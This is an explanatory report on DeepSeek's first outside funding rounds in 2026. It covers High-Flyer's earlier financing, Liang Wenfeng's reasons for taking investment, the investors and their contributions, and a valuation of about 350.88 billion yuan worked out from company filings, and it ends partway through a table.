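# DeepSeek's first outside funding: the June and October 2026 rounds

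## 2023 to early 2026: DeepSeek without outside investors

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download and run. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and he remains its chief executive. The company became known worldwide when it released two models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's models on several industry tests, and a global sell-off of technology shares followed, as Quartz recounted in *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now*.

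Until 2026, DeepSeek raised no capital from anyone other than Liang and High-Flyer. That year it raised two outside rounds. Press reports gathered by Liu Xiaojie 刘晓洁 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, put the June round at about 51 billion yuan (some $7.5 billion) and the second, which began in July, at about 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). DeepSeek has not confirmed either sum.

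### A hedge fund's fees and a hedge fund's chips

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning that it uses statistical models to choose its trades. It started in 2015 and managed about 100 billion yuan by 2021, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Liang (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023). Such a firm typically earns a yearly fee on the money it manages plus a share of the gains. The firm's owners keep what is left after costs and can spend it on an AI laboratory without asking the fund's clients.

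High-Flyer has not published its profits. Its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and it managed more than 70 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, estimated that this could have brought High-Flyer more than $700 million in revenue, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% share of gains. That is consistent with the reported return. If the funds ended the year at 70 billion yuan and clients neither added nor withdrew money, the gain was about 25 billion yuan, and a 20% share of that is 5 billion yuan, or roughly $700 million before adding the management fee. High-Flyer had to pay staff and taxes out of this revenue, and the fee rates are an outsider's assumption. 2025 was also an unusually good year for Chinese quantitative funds, which returned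 30.5% on average.

The fund also contributed hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The industry calls these chips, and the data centres and electricity they need, "compute". Liang told Yu that High-Flyer had gone from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Its first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. The second, in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then among the best chips for AI. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a technical paper by High-Flyer's engineers, confirms the 10,000 A100s and reports that the design roughly halved the cost of construction and gave 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system.

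The timing of the purchase mattered because in October 2022 the United States made it illegal for Nvidia to export the A100 to China. By the spring of 2023, no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 GPUs, according to a report in the magazine Caijing that Yu cites. High-Flyer was one of them. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for trading and attributed the purchase to curiosity. He compared it to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. DeepSeek therefore started with access to GPUs that a new AI company would normally have to raise money to buy. In 2025 its researchers acknowledged owning A100s and said they had used them to prepare the experiments for R1, CTV News reported.

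Accounts differ on whose money funded DeepSeek. Liang spoke in 2023 of High-Flyer's research budget. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, writes of High-Flyer's balance sheet, while the technology news site The Information reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. The difference is smaller than it sounds because Liang controlled both companies. He owned most of High-Flyer and 84% of DeepSeek, with the rest held by people tied to the fund, according to Gülen (2025), in *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding*. None of these accounts gives the amount that High-Flyer passed to DeepSeek.

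### The price of one training run and the cost of the company

DeepSeek's best-known spending figure, which is often misread, is the $5.576 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives as the cost of training V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's top chip made for the Chinese market, and the main stage of training took less than two months. The $5.576 million is therefore a notional rental bill for one successful run, and the report says it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on design and data. Turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and that figure also covers only training.

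These sums exclude most of what a laboratory does. One example is the development of multi-head latent attention, a technique that sharply cuts the memory a model needs while it is answering. Liang says it began as one young researcher's idea and that a team then spent months getting it to work. The $5.6 million figure does not include the salaries and GPU-hours for that work. The salaries are also high. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek pays on the scale of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

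Two kinds of evidence on the larger cost give very different figures. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million for operating them. Their outside estimate covers machines that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared, some of them used for trading. People familiar with DeepSeek's finances put its losses at 935 million yuan (about $140 million) in 2025 and 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

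Adding revenue to the loss gives a rough estimate of DeepSeek's total spending. Its revenue in 2025 was about a tenth of the 475 million yuan it took in over the following seven months, so its costs that year were under 1 billion yuan, or about 80 million a month. By the same calculation, costs doubled to about 170 million a month in 2026. The yearly loss can look small beside the price of the servers, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years and some of the machines may belong to High-Flyer, but it is the better guide to DeepSeek's annual running costs. Li estimates that High-Flyer's revenue in 2025 was about five times DeepSeek's loss. Liang could therefore afford the company at its size then, but these figures don't show whether he could have afforded a much bigger one.

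### How a funding round works

A company that wants investors' money usually creates new shares and sells them. For example, a founder might hold 600 of a company's 800 shares, and the staff the other 200. The founder and an investor agree that the company is worth 80 million yuan before the investment, or 100,000 yuan per share. This is the pre-money valuation. The investor then pays 20 million yuan for 200 new shares. The post-money valuation is 100 million yuan, which is the pre-money valuation plus the new cash.

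| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 600 | 75% | 600 | 60% |
| Staff | 200 | 25% | 200 | 20% |
| Investor | 0 | 0% | 200 | 20% |
| Total | 800 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

The founder still holds 600 shares worth 60 million yuan, but they are now a smaller fraction of the company, which investors call dilution. Dilution reduces the founder's influence but not their wealth. A second round on the same scale would cut the founder's stake from 60% to 48%, less than half the votes if each share carries one. A founder can limit dilution by buying some of the new shares. If the founder in the example had paid 8 million of the 20 million yuan, their stake would have fallen only to 68%. Liang did this in June 2026, when he put in about 20 billion yuan himself.

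A few other terms recur in reports of the two rounds. Registered capital is the nominal capital that a Chinese company enters in the official register. It determines each owner's share of the company and can be far smaller than the amount investors pay. DeepSeek's was only about 19.9 million yuan in November 2026, according to Liu. In a limited partnership, limited partners supply money and a general partner makes the decisions. Most of DeepSeek's new investors invested through two such partnerships. A lock-up is a period during which an investor may not sell. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company with 10 million yuan of sales in June has annualised revenue of 120 million, even if its later sales differ.

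### Liang and the investors

Most of what Liang has said in public about investors comes from two interviews with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business news company 36Kr. In the first, in May 2023, he said that DeepSeek was talking to possible funders and that many venture capitalists had doubts. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies with their clients' money and have to return that money within a limited period, so they need to be able to sell their stakes or have the companies list on a stock market. Liang said that these firms also wanted products on the market quickly, and that a laboratory which put research first would find it hard to raise money from them. He said that basic research earned a very low return, and that OpenAI's first backers had not been thinking of returns when they put money in.

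He did have other resources. High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of that if needed. DeepSeek also already had computing power and engineers. The English translation of the interview calls these "half the chips", meaning gambling chips, or half the stake he needed to take part.

Other accounts agree that investors were reluctant. Patel and colleagues write that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors had little interest in AI at the time and worried about the lack of a business model. According to Quartz, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had sought venture capital before its success and been turned down. Neither account names a firm or gives a date, but together with Liang's own words they make it fairly clear that investors rejected DeepSeek before it began refusing outside money.

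In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at a price so low that ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut theirs. In his second interview, that July, Liang said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, in the translation ChinaTalk published as *Deepseek*; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. "Never" seems inconsistent with the search for funders a year earlier, but the claim is more believable for 2024, when High-Flyer was paying the bills and DeepSeek could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips at any price. The shortage was worse for Chinese laboratories because, by Liang's estimate, they needed up to four times as much computing power for the same result. He attributed half of this gap to less efficient models and training, and half to less efficient use of data.

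Liang also argued more generally that more investment does not bring more innovation, since otherwise the big companies would already have monopolised it. This shows that money is not sufficient for innovation, but not that a laboratory can do without it. He conceded in the same interview that the cost of innovation was "definitely not low".

His plans for the company offered little to a conventional investor. DeepSeek would keep publishing its models because, he told Waves, keeping a model closed protects its owner only for a while. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned the respect of engineers it wanted to hire, and that rivals could not copy its team or what the team had learned. He was not seeking a quick profit, set prices only slightly above cost, and was content to leave applications to other companies. Waves described DeepSeek as profitable at that point, but it lost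 935 million yuan the following year. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues believed it was selling access to its models at cost to win customers.

R1 attracted investors to DeepSeek. On 19 February 2025 The Information reported that the company was weighing outside money "for the first time", although there had been funding talks in 2023. It said DeepSeek had stayed away from investors partly to avoid pressure to turn its research into products too quickly. Liang had told Waves something similar. Alibaba and Chinese state funds had shown interest, according to The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (2025), at a time when a rush of new users was causing outages and DeepSeek needed more chips and servers. A day later a person inside DeepSeek called the report a "rumor", according to Xu's *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is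 Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says* (2025).

The Wall Street Journal's report in March gave a further reason for avoiding investors that is not prominent in the Waves interviews, which was Liang's wish to keep control. According to the passage quoted in Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*, Liang had told associates that he was in no hurry to take investment, and he feared that outsiders would interfere in DeepSeek's decisions. He was especially wary of investors linked to the Chinese government because their involvement might make it harder for DeepSeek to win acceptance abroad. The state-owned Bank of China had reportedly offered a low-interest loan, which would have raised cash without diluting ownership. These claims rest on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence of Liang's thinking than his own statements about venture capital, but they fit his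 later efforts to keep control when he did take investors' money.

Liang held out against outside investment for another year. In January 2026, after High-Flyer's 2025 results came out, Li told Bloomberg that Liang now had more money for a bigger team and more computing power. By April, news had spread that DeepSeek was looking for investors.

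## April and May 2026: the decision to take outside money

On 17 April 2026 The Information, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was in talks to raise outside capital for the first time. The company wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's same-day summary, *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026). On those terms investors would have received about 3% of the company. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not comment. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*, reported that people at state-owned investment institutions considered the news highly credible and said places in the round were extremely scarce.

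### Seven weeks of reports

Five days later, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, were in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion, double the earlier figure. One of its four sources attributed the increase to strong investor interest in the first discussions. Tencent proposed to buy as much as 20% of DeepSeek, which was reluctant to sell that much, according to a Bloomberg report of 24 April relayed by the website Claw Times. At a $20 billion valuation, that stake would have cost about $4 billion, more than ten times what DeepSeek had first asked for.

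In May the talks grew again. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks* reported that the state chip fund known as the Big Fund (officially the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund) was seeking to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. Two days later The Information reported that DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan and that Liang planned to write the biggest cheque himself. Tencent's proposed investment had shrunk to about 6 billion yuan for a stake of roughly 2%, according to Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. On 22 May the battery maker CATL, which was trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres, joined the list of likely investors.

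By early June the list of investors was nearly final. Liang would put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion, according to Reuters' sources as cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026). That left about 15 billion for other investors. The National AI Fund, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com were in the last stages of talks, and the sources expected fewer than ten investors in all.

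| Date (2026) | Outlet | Amount | Valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | The Information | At least $300 million | At least $10 billion | – |
| 22 April | The Information | – | More than $20 billion | Tencent, Alibaba |
| 24 April | Bloomberg, via Claw Times | Up to 20% of the company, for Tencent alone | More than $20 billion | Tencent, Alibaba |
| 6 May | Financial Times | – | About $45 billion | Big Fund, Tencent, possibly Liang |
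| 8 May | The Information | Up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) | – | Liang |
| 4 June | Reuters, via TechNode | About 50 billion yuan | 350–400 billion yuan ($49–56 billion), post-money | Liang, Tencent, CATL, National AI Fund, NetEase, JD.com |

Alibaba is not named in these reports after April. The Financial Times named only Tencent alongside the Big Fund in early May, and Alibaba was not on Reuters' list in June. None of these reports gives a reason. Alibaba and Tencent both develop their own models and compete with DeepSeek, so rivalry alone can't explain why only Tencent stayed.

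The Big Fund did not lead the round either. DeepSeek would have been an unusual investment for the fund, which had not publicly backed any other Chinese developer of large language models. Its third phase raised $47 billion in 2024 to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials. Fortune (2026) nevertheless treated the investment as settled on 19 May, writing that the money had come from the Chinese government. Jiang (2026) reported a month later in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest backer, contrary to the earlier speculation. The state investor in Reuters' near-final list was the National AI Fund. Liang's wish to put in the most money himself may have left little room for an outside lead investor, but this is an inference from the order of events.

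### How the valuation rose fivefold

The first price was probably well below what investors would have paid. The Financial Times reported that Liang initially wanted to raise only a nominal sum, and the existing owners lose little by selling 3% of a company cheaply. GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) called the valuation unusually low and interpreted it as a deliberate way to select investors. A low price attracts more investors than the round can take, which lets the founder choose among them. But this is a commentator's interpretation, and a simpler explanation is that nobody had yet tested the market.

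Investors could also compare DeepSeek with two rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both listed in Hong Kong in January. MiniMax was worth about $40 billion in late April, according to the Bloomberg report, and Zhipu $52 billion in early May, according to the Financial Times. Next to them, $10 billion for the best-known Chinese laboratory looked cheap. But the comparison was unreliable because the rivals' valuations changed so much. By 17 June MiniMax was worth $17.7 billion and Zhipu $95 billion, according to Jiang's figures.

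At a valuation of $45 billion, investors would have been paying more than 6,000 times DeepSeek's 2025 revenue. They were betting on its future models, so news about those models mattered. DeepSeek released V4, its new flagship, on 24 April, after its valuation had doubled once and before it doubled again. EqualOcean noted that the release ended rumours of an "indefinite delay". DeepSeek had also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which helps to explain why a state semiconductor fund took an interest.

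A small part of the increase arises because Reuters' June figure is post-money, meaning it includes the new investment. It corresponds to a pre-money valuation of about $42–49 billion, still more than four times the figure in the first report.

The higher valuation made a larger round practical. Selling $7.35 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion would have given the buyers 42% of DeepSeek. At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, the same sum buys about 15%.

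### Liang's capital increase

During the talks, Liang increased his direct stake in DeepSeek. He contributed the full 5 million yuan that raised the company's registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, according to Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*, published on 28 April.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's registered capital | 10 million yuan | 15 million yuan |
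| Liang's direct part | 100,000 yuan | 5.1 million yuan |
| Liang's direct stake | 1% | 34% |

The jump in Liang's direct stake from 1% to 34% overstates the change in his power, because he already controlled most of DeepSeek through other entities. GMT Eight put his total holding before the increase at 84.29%, of which 83.29 points were indirect. The new shares diluted the indirect holding by a third, to about 55.5%. Adding the direct 34% gives 89.5%, the figure the Financial Times took from company filings in May. On paper, about 5% of DeepSeek therefore moved from the other holders to Liang. At a valuation of $20 billion, that was worth about $1 billion, while the registered contribution was 5 million yuan (about $730,000).

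DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* drew attention to the one-third threshold for a veto under Chinese company law. The most important decisions, such as changing a company's articles or merging it, require two thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block them. Liang did not need a veto while he controlled over 80% of the company, but holding 34% in his own name would matter if he lost control of the entities that held the rest. That 34% would fall just below one third if the company sold even a 3% stake in new shares and he bought none of them.

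### The investor meeting in May

Liang explained his plans to investors at an online meeting in May. A source told Jiang that Liang repeatedly stressed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. The source also said Liang wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of models and nothing else.

A much fuller account appeared in late July, when a Chinese transcript of a four-hour meeting spread online. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial information site, carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and many of its phrases are garbled. Bloomberg said in a report carried by Fortune (2026) that it had not verified the transcript either. There is still good reason to think the transcript is largely genuine. It matches what Jiang's source described five weeks earlier, and people familiar with the matter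 told Bloomberg that Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors. The moderator in the transcript asks the audience not to record the screen or pass on figures.

In the transcript, Liang argues that models already outperform people when they have complete instructions and background, but that nobody can supply all of it. After two months at a company, a new employee can act on a request to fetch a colleague, whereas a model has to be told who the colleague is, where to look and what to bear in mind. He says models lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience as a person does. He places this third in a series of steps, after chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and this year's step, agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Next would come models that develop their own successors, and only then robots. He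 admits that no one has found a method for continual learning that works well, and when an investor asks how long AGI will take, he gives no date. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

He also told investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models, probably including the strongest. Other companies can run a published model and sell access to it, which would seem to threaten DeepSeek's sales. Liang says DeepSeek runs its models more cheaply than anyone else. It sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months, and at those prices, he says, competitors with higher costs can't make a profit. He concedes that this works only while DeepSeek's margins stay moderate, since a company that wanted a hundredfold profit could easily be undercut. He adds that a company hoping to take 5% of the world's economic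 output would lose to a rival content with 1%. That is an argument for low prices more than for open models, because a company with closed models could keep its prices low too.

Liang was relaxed about revenue. He described the chatbot and the sale of access to businesses as by-products of research, and said DeepSeek was very far from turning fully commercial. He thought business sales could still reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 if DeepSeek could buy enough chips, and that at $1 billion they might cover all its costs, including research. DeepSeek was spending about $300 million a year in early 2026, so he seems to have expected costs to roughly triple. An investor asked how he would balance pure research with the public shareholders that a listing would bring. Liang thought he could have both, and said that in the worst case selling access to the models could support a listed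 company by itself.

He told the investors that he had chosen them carefully, because their interests were close to DeepSeek's and they were the least hostile to it. He said that DeepSeek's only core interest was keeping its team together, and that he would not give this up.

### Why Liang changed his mind

That remark supports the explanation given most often in April. The Financial Times reported that Liang's first aim was to put a value on his staff's stock options so that rivals would find it harder to poach his researchers. AI researchers typically receive most of their pay in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. An option is worth the difference between that price and the share's value, but nobody outside DeepSeek had ever bought a share, so its staff couldn't tell what their options were worth. If investors valued the company at $10 billion, an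 option on 0.01% of it would be worth up to $1 million, and at $50 billion, up to $5 million.

Several employees had already left. Guo Daya, who played a key part in R1, went to ByteDance for a package reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first model, moved to Tencent, and Luo Fuli, who had helped to develop V2, now leads Xiaomi's model team. An industry insider quoted in Yicai's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* thought the options plan came "too late". Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek has lost fewer people than its competitors, but he also calls departures its greatest risk and says the round has largely removed that risk because staff received sizeable options. He reportedly made the investors, who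 included Tencent, promise not to hire DeepSeek's employees or fund companies that they might leave to start.

Only a great expansion could use 50 billion yuan. Pricing options required far less, and at DeepSeek's running costs of about 170 million yuan a month, $300 million would have lasted a year and 50 billion yuan more than two decades. In April the US company Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model it described as able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that the release changed his mind about outside funding. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), which relayed the report, he concluded that matching such models would take far more money for data and compute.

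The dates suggest that Mythos explains the size of the round better than its beginning. DeepSeek was already talking to investors by 17 April, so Liang would have had about two weeks at most to react, and a founder alarmed by Mythos would probably have asked for more than $300 million. But The Information's first report did mention compute as a purpose, so the motive may have been there from the start on a smaller scale. A prospective investor gave the Financial Times another reason the round grew, saying the higher valuation had made it attractive to raise more for computing. Both explanations could be true, since Liang could have wanted more money because of Mythos and been able to raise it because of the higher valuation.

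His remarks to investors also point to compute, though less consistently. At one point in the transcript he says neither money nor resources are a problem, but later he calls resources the biggest bottleneck and says even the whole 50 billion yuan would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. As in 2024, he complains that China cannot get enough chips, but he now adds that Chinese laboratories invest much less than American ones.

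Market observers cited in Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 23)* (2026) suggested that delays to V4, along with the departures, had also pushed DeepSeek towards investors. DeepSeek released the model the next day, which makes technical trouble a less likely explanation, although a shortage of chips could have caused both the delay and the search for money. EqualOcean pointed to the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax as another reason. The listings probably mattered most for their effect on DeepSeek's staff, since employees of a listed rival can check the value of their shares every day and, once any lock-up ends, sell them.

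## June and July 2026: the first round's amounts, investors and valuation

DeepSeek closed the June round on 16 June 2026, two months after news of the talks came out. The National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *DeepSeek首轮融资完成* (2026) relayed the date and most of the contributions from the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper. That week The Wall Street Journal and The Information also reported that the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to the Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond to questions from the news agency AFP, and its investors had not confirmed the reports either, according to TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026).

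"Closed" probably means that the investors had signed and were paying. The clients of one fund in the round had paid in their money by 17 June, but one client did not learn until 15 July that the fund's investment in DeepSeek was complete. News of the change in the company register came out the same day.

### Who paid

| Investor | Description | Reported contribution (billion yuan) | Implied stake |
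|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder and chief executive | 20 | – |
| Tencent | Internet company, owner of WeChat | 10 | 2.85% |
| CATL and its affiliate Puquan Capital | Battery maker and a linked investment firm | 5 | 1.42% |
| NetEase | Games company | 3 | 0.85% |
| JD.com | Online retailer | 3 | 0.85% |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital firm | 3 | 0.85% |
| Monolith | Investment firm | 3 | 0.83% |
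| Loyal Valley Capital | Private equity firm | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| Shixiang | Technology investment firm | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| National AI Fund | State-backed fund | 0.98 | 0.28% |

All the contributions are approximate, and all but the last come from the National Business Daily's item. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) put the National AI Fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan. The slightly lower figure in the table is the fund's 0.28% stake, as listed in the company register, multiplied by a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. That valuation is derived from a filing by one of Monolith's clients, and the other stakes in the table are based on it too.

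The ten contributions add up to 50.98 billion yuan, consistent with reports of "more than 50 billion". The same filing lists Monolith's investment as 2.9 billion yuan rather than 3 billion, which lowers the total to 50.88 billion.

About 20 billion yuan of this was Liang's own money. Jiang described Liang's share as nearly half of the round, but it is closer to two fifths. Outside investors put in about 31 billion yuan, or $4.6 billion. Headlines about a first external round of $7.4 billion are misleading because that figure includes Liang's money.

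Tencent supplied about a third of the outside money. It had proposed in April to buy as much as 20% of DeepSeek but ended up with less than 3%. Tencent, CATL, NetEase and JD.com together accounted for 21 billion yuan, so about two thirds of the outside money came from operating companies and their affiliates rather than from independent investment firms. None of the four investment firms had been on the near-final list that Reuters' sources gave in early June. The sources had expected fewer than ten investors, but there were ten including Liang, if CATL and Puquan count as one.

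The National AI Fund's contribution was about 3% of the outside money and 2% of the whole round. These figures don't support Fortune's statement in May that DeepSeek's money came from the Chinese government. The state's share could be larger, since the investment firms may have state-owned clients, but Liang, Tencent and CATL together supplied more than two thirds of the total.

### Two filings from listed companies

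As a private company, DeepSeek does not have to publish the terms on which it sells shares. Listed companies have to disclose much more about their investments, and two of them had put money into funds that took part in the round. They were the luggage maker Anhui Korrun and the medical electronics company Jiuan Medical (Andon Health in English).

Korrun's route into DeepSeek was long. On 29 May a subsidiary signed an agreement to put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith, as Korrun had announced in 开润股份's *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026). The fund invested in a partnership, and the partnership invested in DeepSeek. On 16 July Korrun disclosed that the fund had used 2.9 billion yuan to acquire an indirect stake of 0.8265%. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, worked out for Reuters what this meant for the company as a whole:

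2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.8265% = 350.88 billion yuan

This was $51.8 billion at that day's exchange rate. A second notice, 开润股份's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), gives Korrun's own indirect stake as 0.0114%. Dividing 40 million yuan by that percentage gives the same valuation, but this is not an independent check, because Korrun's stake is its share of the fund's stake.

Jiuan's disclosure is a better check. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reported that Jiuan's Hong Kong subsidiary invested 750 million yuan through a Shixiang vehicle for an indirect stake of about 0.21% (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Jiuan therefore supplied about half of Shixiang's contribution. Jiuan's figures give a valuation of 357 billion yuan, but because the stake is rounded to two digits, the valuation could be anywhere from about 349 billion to 366 billion. That range includes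 Korrun's 350.88 billion.

These stakes were small, but they drove up both companies' shares. Korrun's outperformed the market by more than 30 percentage points over three trading days, which obliged the company to publish its second notice. Korrun warned in it that DeepSeek was still at an early stage and that Korrun might not get all its money back. Jiuan's shares triggered a similar notice after two days. Andon Health's *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026) attributes the movement to market sentiment and speculation, and says the company's business had not changed significantly. The company also expected a profit of 2.8–3.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, mostly from gains on its technology investments, which makes a 750-million-yuan investment by a medical company less surprising.

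### Four valuations for one round

Before these filings, the press had published different valuations. The Information and The Wall Street Journal both reported more than $50 billion. *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, by Jennifer Read, put the valuation at more than 330 billion yuan, and a source told Jiang it was about 400 billion yuan.

The first two agree with Korrun's filing. At the mid-July exchange rate, $50 billion was 339 billion yuan, so a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan was "more than $50 billion". Read's figure is also a minimum. It may be a rounded conversion of the $50 billion, or it may leave out Liang's 20 billion yuan, since 350.88 minus 20 is 330.88.

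Jiang's figure of 400 billion yuan does not fit the filings. At that valuation, Monolith's fund would have received 0.725% of DeepSeek and Jiuan 0.19%. Reuters' sources had given a range of 350–400 billion yuan in early June, before the round closed, so Jiang's source may have been repeating the top of that range. The filings are better evidence than the press figures because they come from companies that had paid for their stakes and answer to the stock exchange for what they publish, whereas the press reports rely on anonymous sources.

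Some doubt remained about what the filings measured. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) and TechNews' *DeepSeek 首輪外部集資估值逾 3,500 億人民幣* (2026) treated the result as the post-money valuation. But Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, noted that neither company had said whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or whether the shares carried different rights. Money paid for existing shares goes to their previous owner and adds nothing to DeepSeek's cash. Reuters therefore called 350.88 billion yuan the valuation implied by one transaction, not the definitive valuation of the round.

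### The register entry in July

The company register removes part of this doubt. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (Ao Jin 敖瑾, STAR Market Daily, 15 July 2026) reported that DeepSeek had two new shareholders and that its registered capital had risen to 16.4475 million yuan. It had been 15 million yuan since Liang's capital increase in April.

| | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holders | 15 million yuan | 15 million yuan | 91.20% |
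| Hangzhou Chengli | – | about 1.4016 million yuan | 8.52% |
| National AI Fund | – | about 0.0459 million yuan | 0.28% |
| Total | 15 million yuan | 16.4475 million yuan | 100% |

The newcomers' combined stake of 8.80% equals the whole increase in registered capital, so the outside investors received newly created capital and their money went to DeepSeek rather than to earlier owners. Press accounts of the deal describe limits on voting and a lock-up, so the new capital may not carry the same rights as the old.

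Every outside investor except the National AI Fund owns its stake through a holding partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. The partnership dates from mid-May, about a month before the round closed, and Ao thought it had probably been set up for this purpose. Tencent holds more than 33% of it through two vehicles. CATL has 11.7%, Monolith 9.7%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG about 10% each. Puquan, Shixiang and Loyal Valley have about 5% each.

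These percentages match the contributions reported in the press. At a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, Chengli's 8.52% of DeepSeek cost about 29.9 billion. A third of that is about 10 billion, which is Tencent's contribution, and 9.7% is about 2.9 billion, which is the contribution from Monolith's fund. By the same calculation, CATL's 5 billion consists of about 3.5 billion from the battery maker itself and 1.5 billion from Puquan.

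The two public records also make it possible to calculate the outside money without using the press figures at all. Korrun's filing gives the valuation and the register gives the newcomers' share:

350.88 billion yuan × 8.80% = 30.88 billion yuan

This calculation assumes that all the outside investors paid the same price, which the match within Chengli supports. The reported contributions without Liang's also add up to 31 billion yuan, once Monolith's is corrected to 2.9 billion. The total for outside money is therefore one of the better-established facts about the round, even though DeepSeek has never announced it.

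### Liang's 20 billion and the pre-money valuation

Liang's contribution is harder to confirm. At the price the others paid, 20 billion yuan would have bought about 940,000 yuan of new registered capital. The July entry shows no such increase, and the existing holders' capital stayed at exactly 15 million yuan. Liang may have paid the money into DeepSeek's capital reserve, an account for shareholders' money that doesn't count as registered capital, and taken no new shares in return. Or the parties may have treated the shares he received in April as part of the same arrangement. The register doesn't show whether either explanation is right, so the 20 billion yuan figure depends on press reports.

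Only outsiders received shares in the round, amounting to 8.8% of DeepSeek. If Liang had bought shares on the same terms as they did, the round's investors would have received 14.5% between them (50.88 billion divided by 350.88 billion), including 5.7% for him.

Subtracting all the new money from the valuation gives an estimate of what the investors thought DeepSeek was worth beforehand:

| | Billion yuan |
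|---|---|
| Post-money valuation | 350.88 |
| Outside money | −30.88 |
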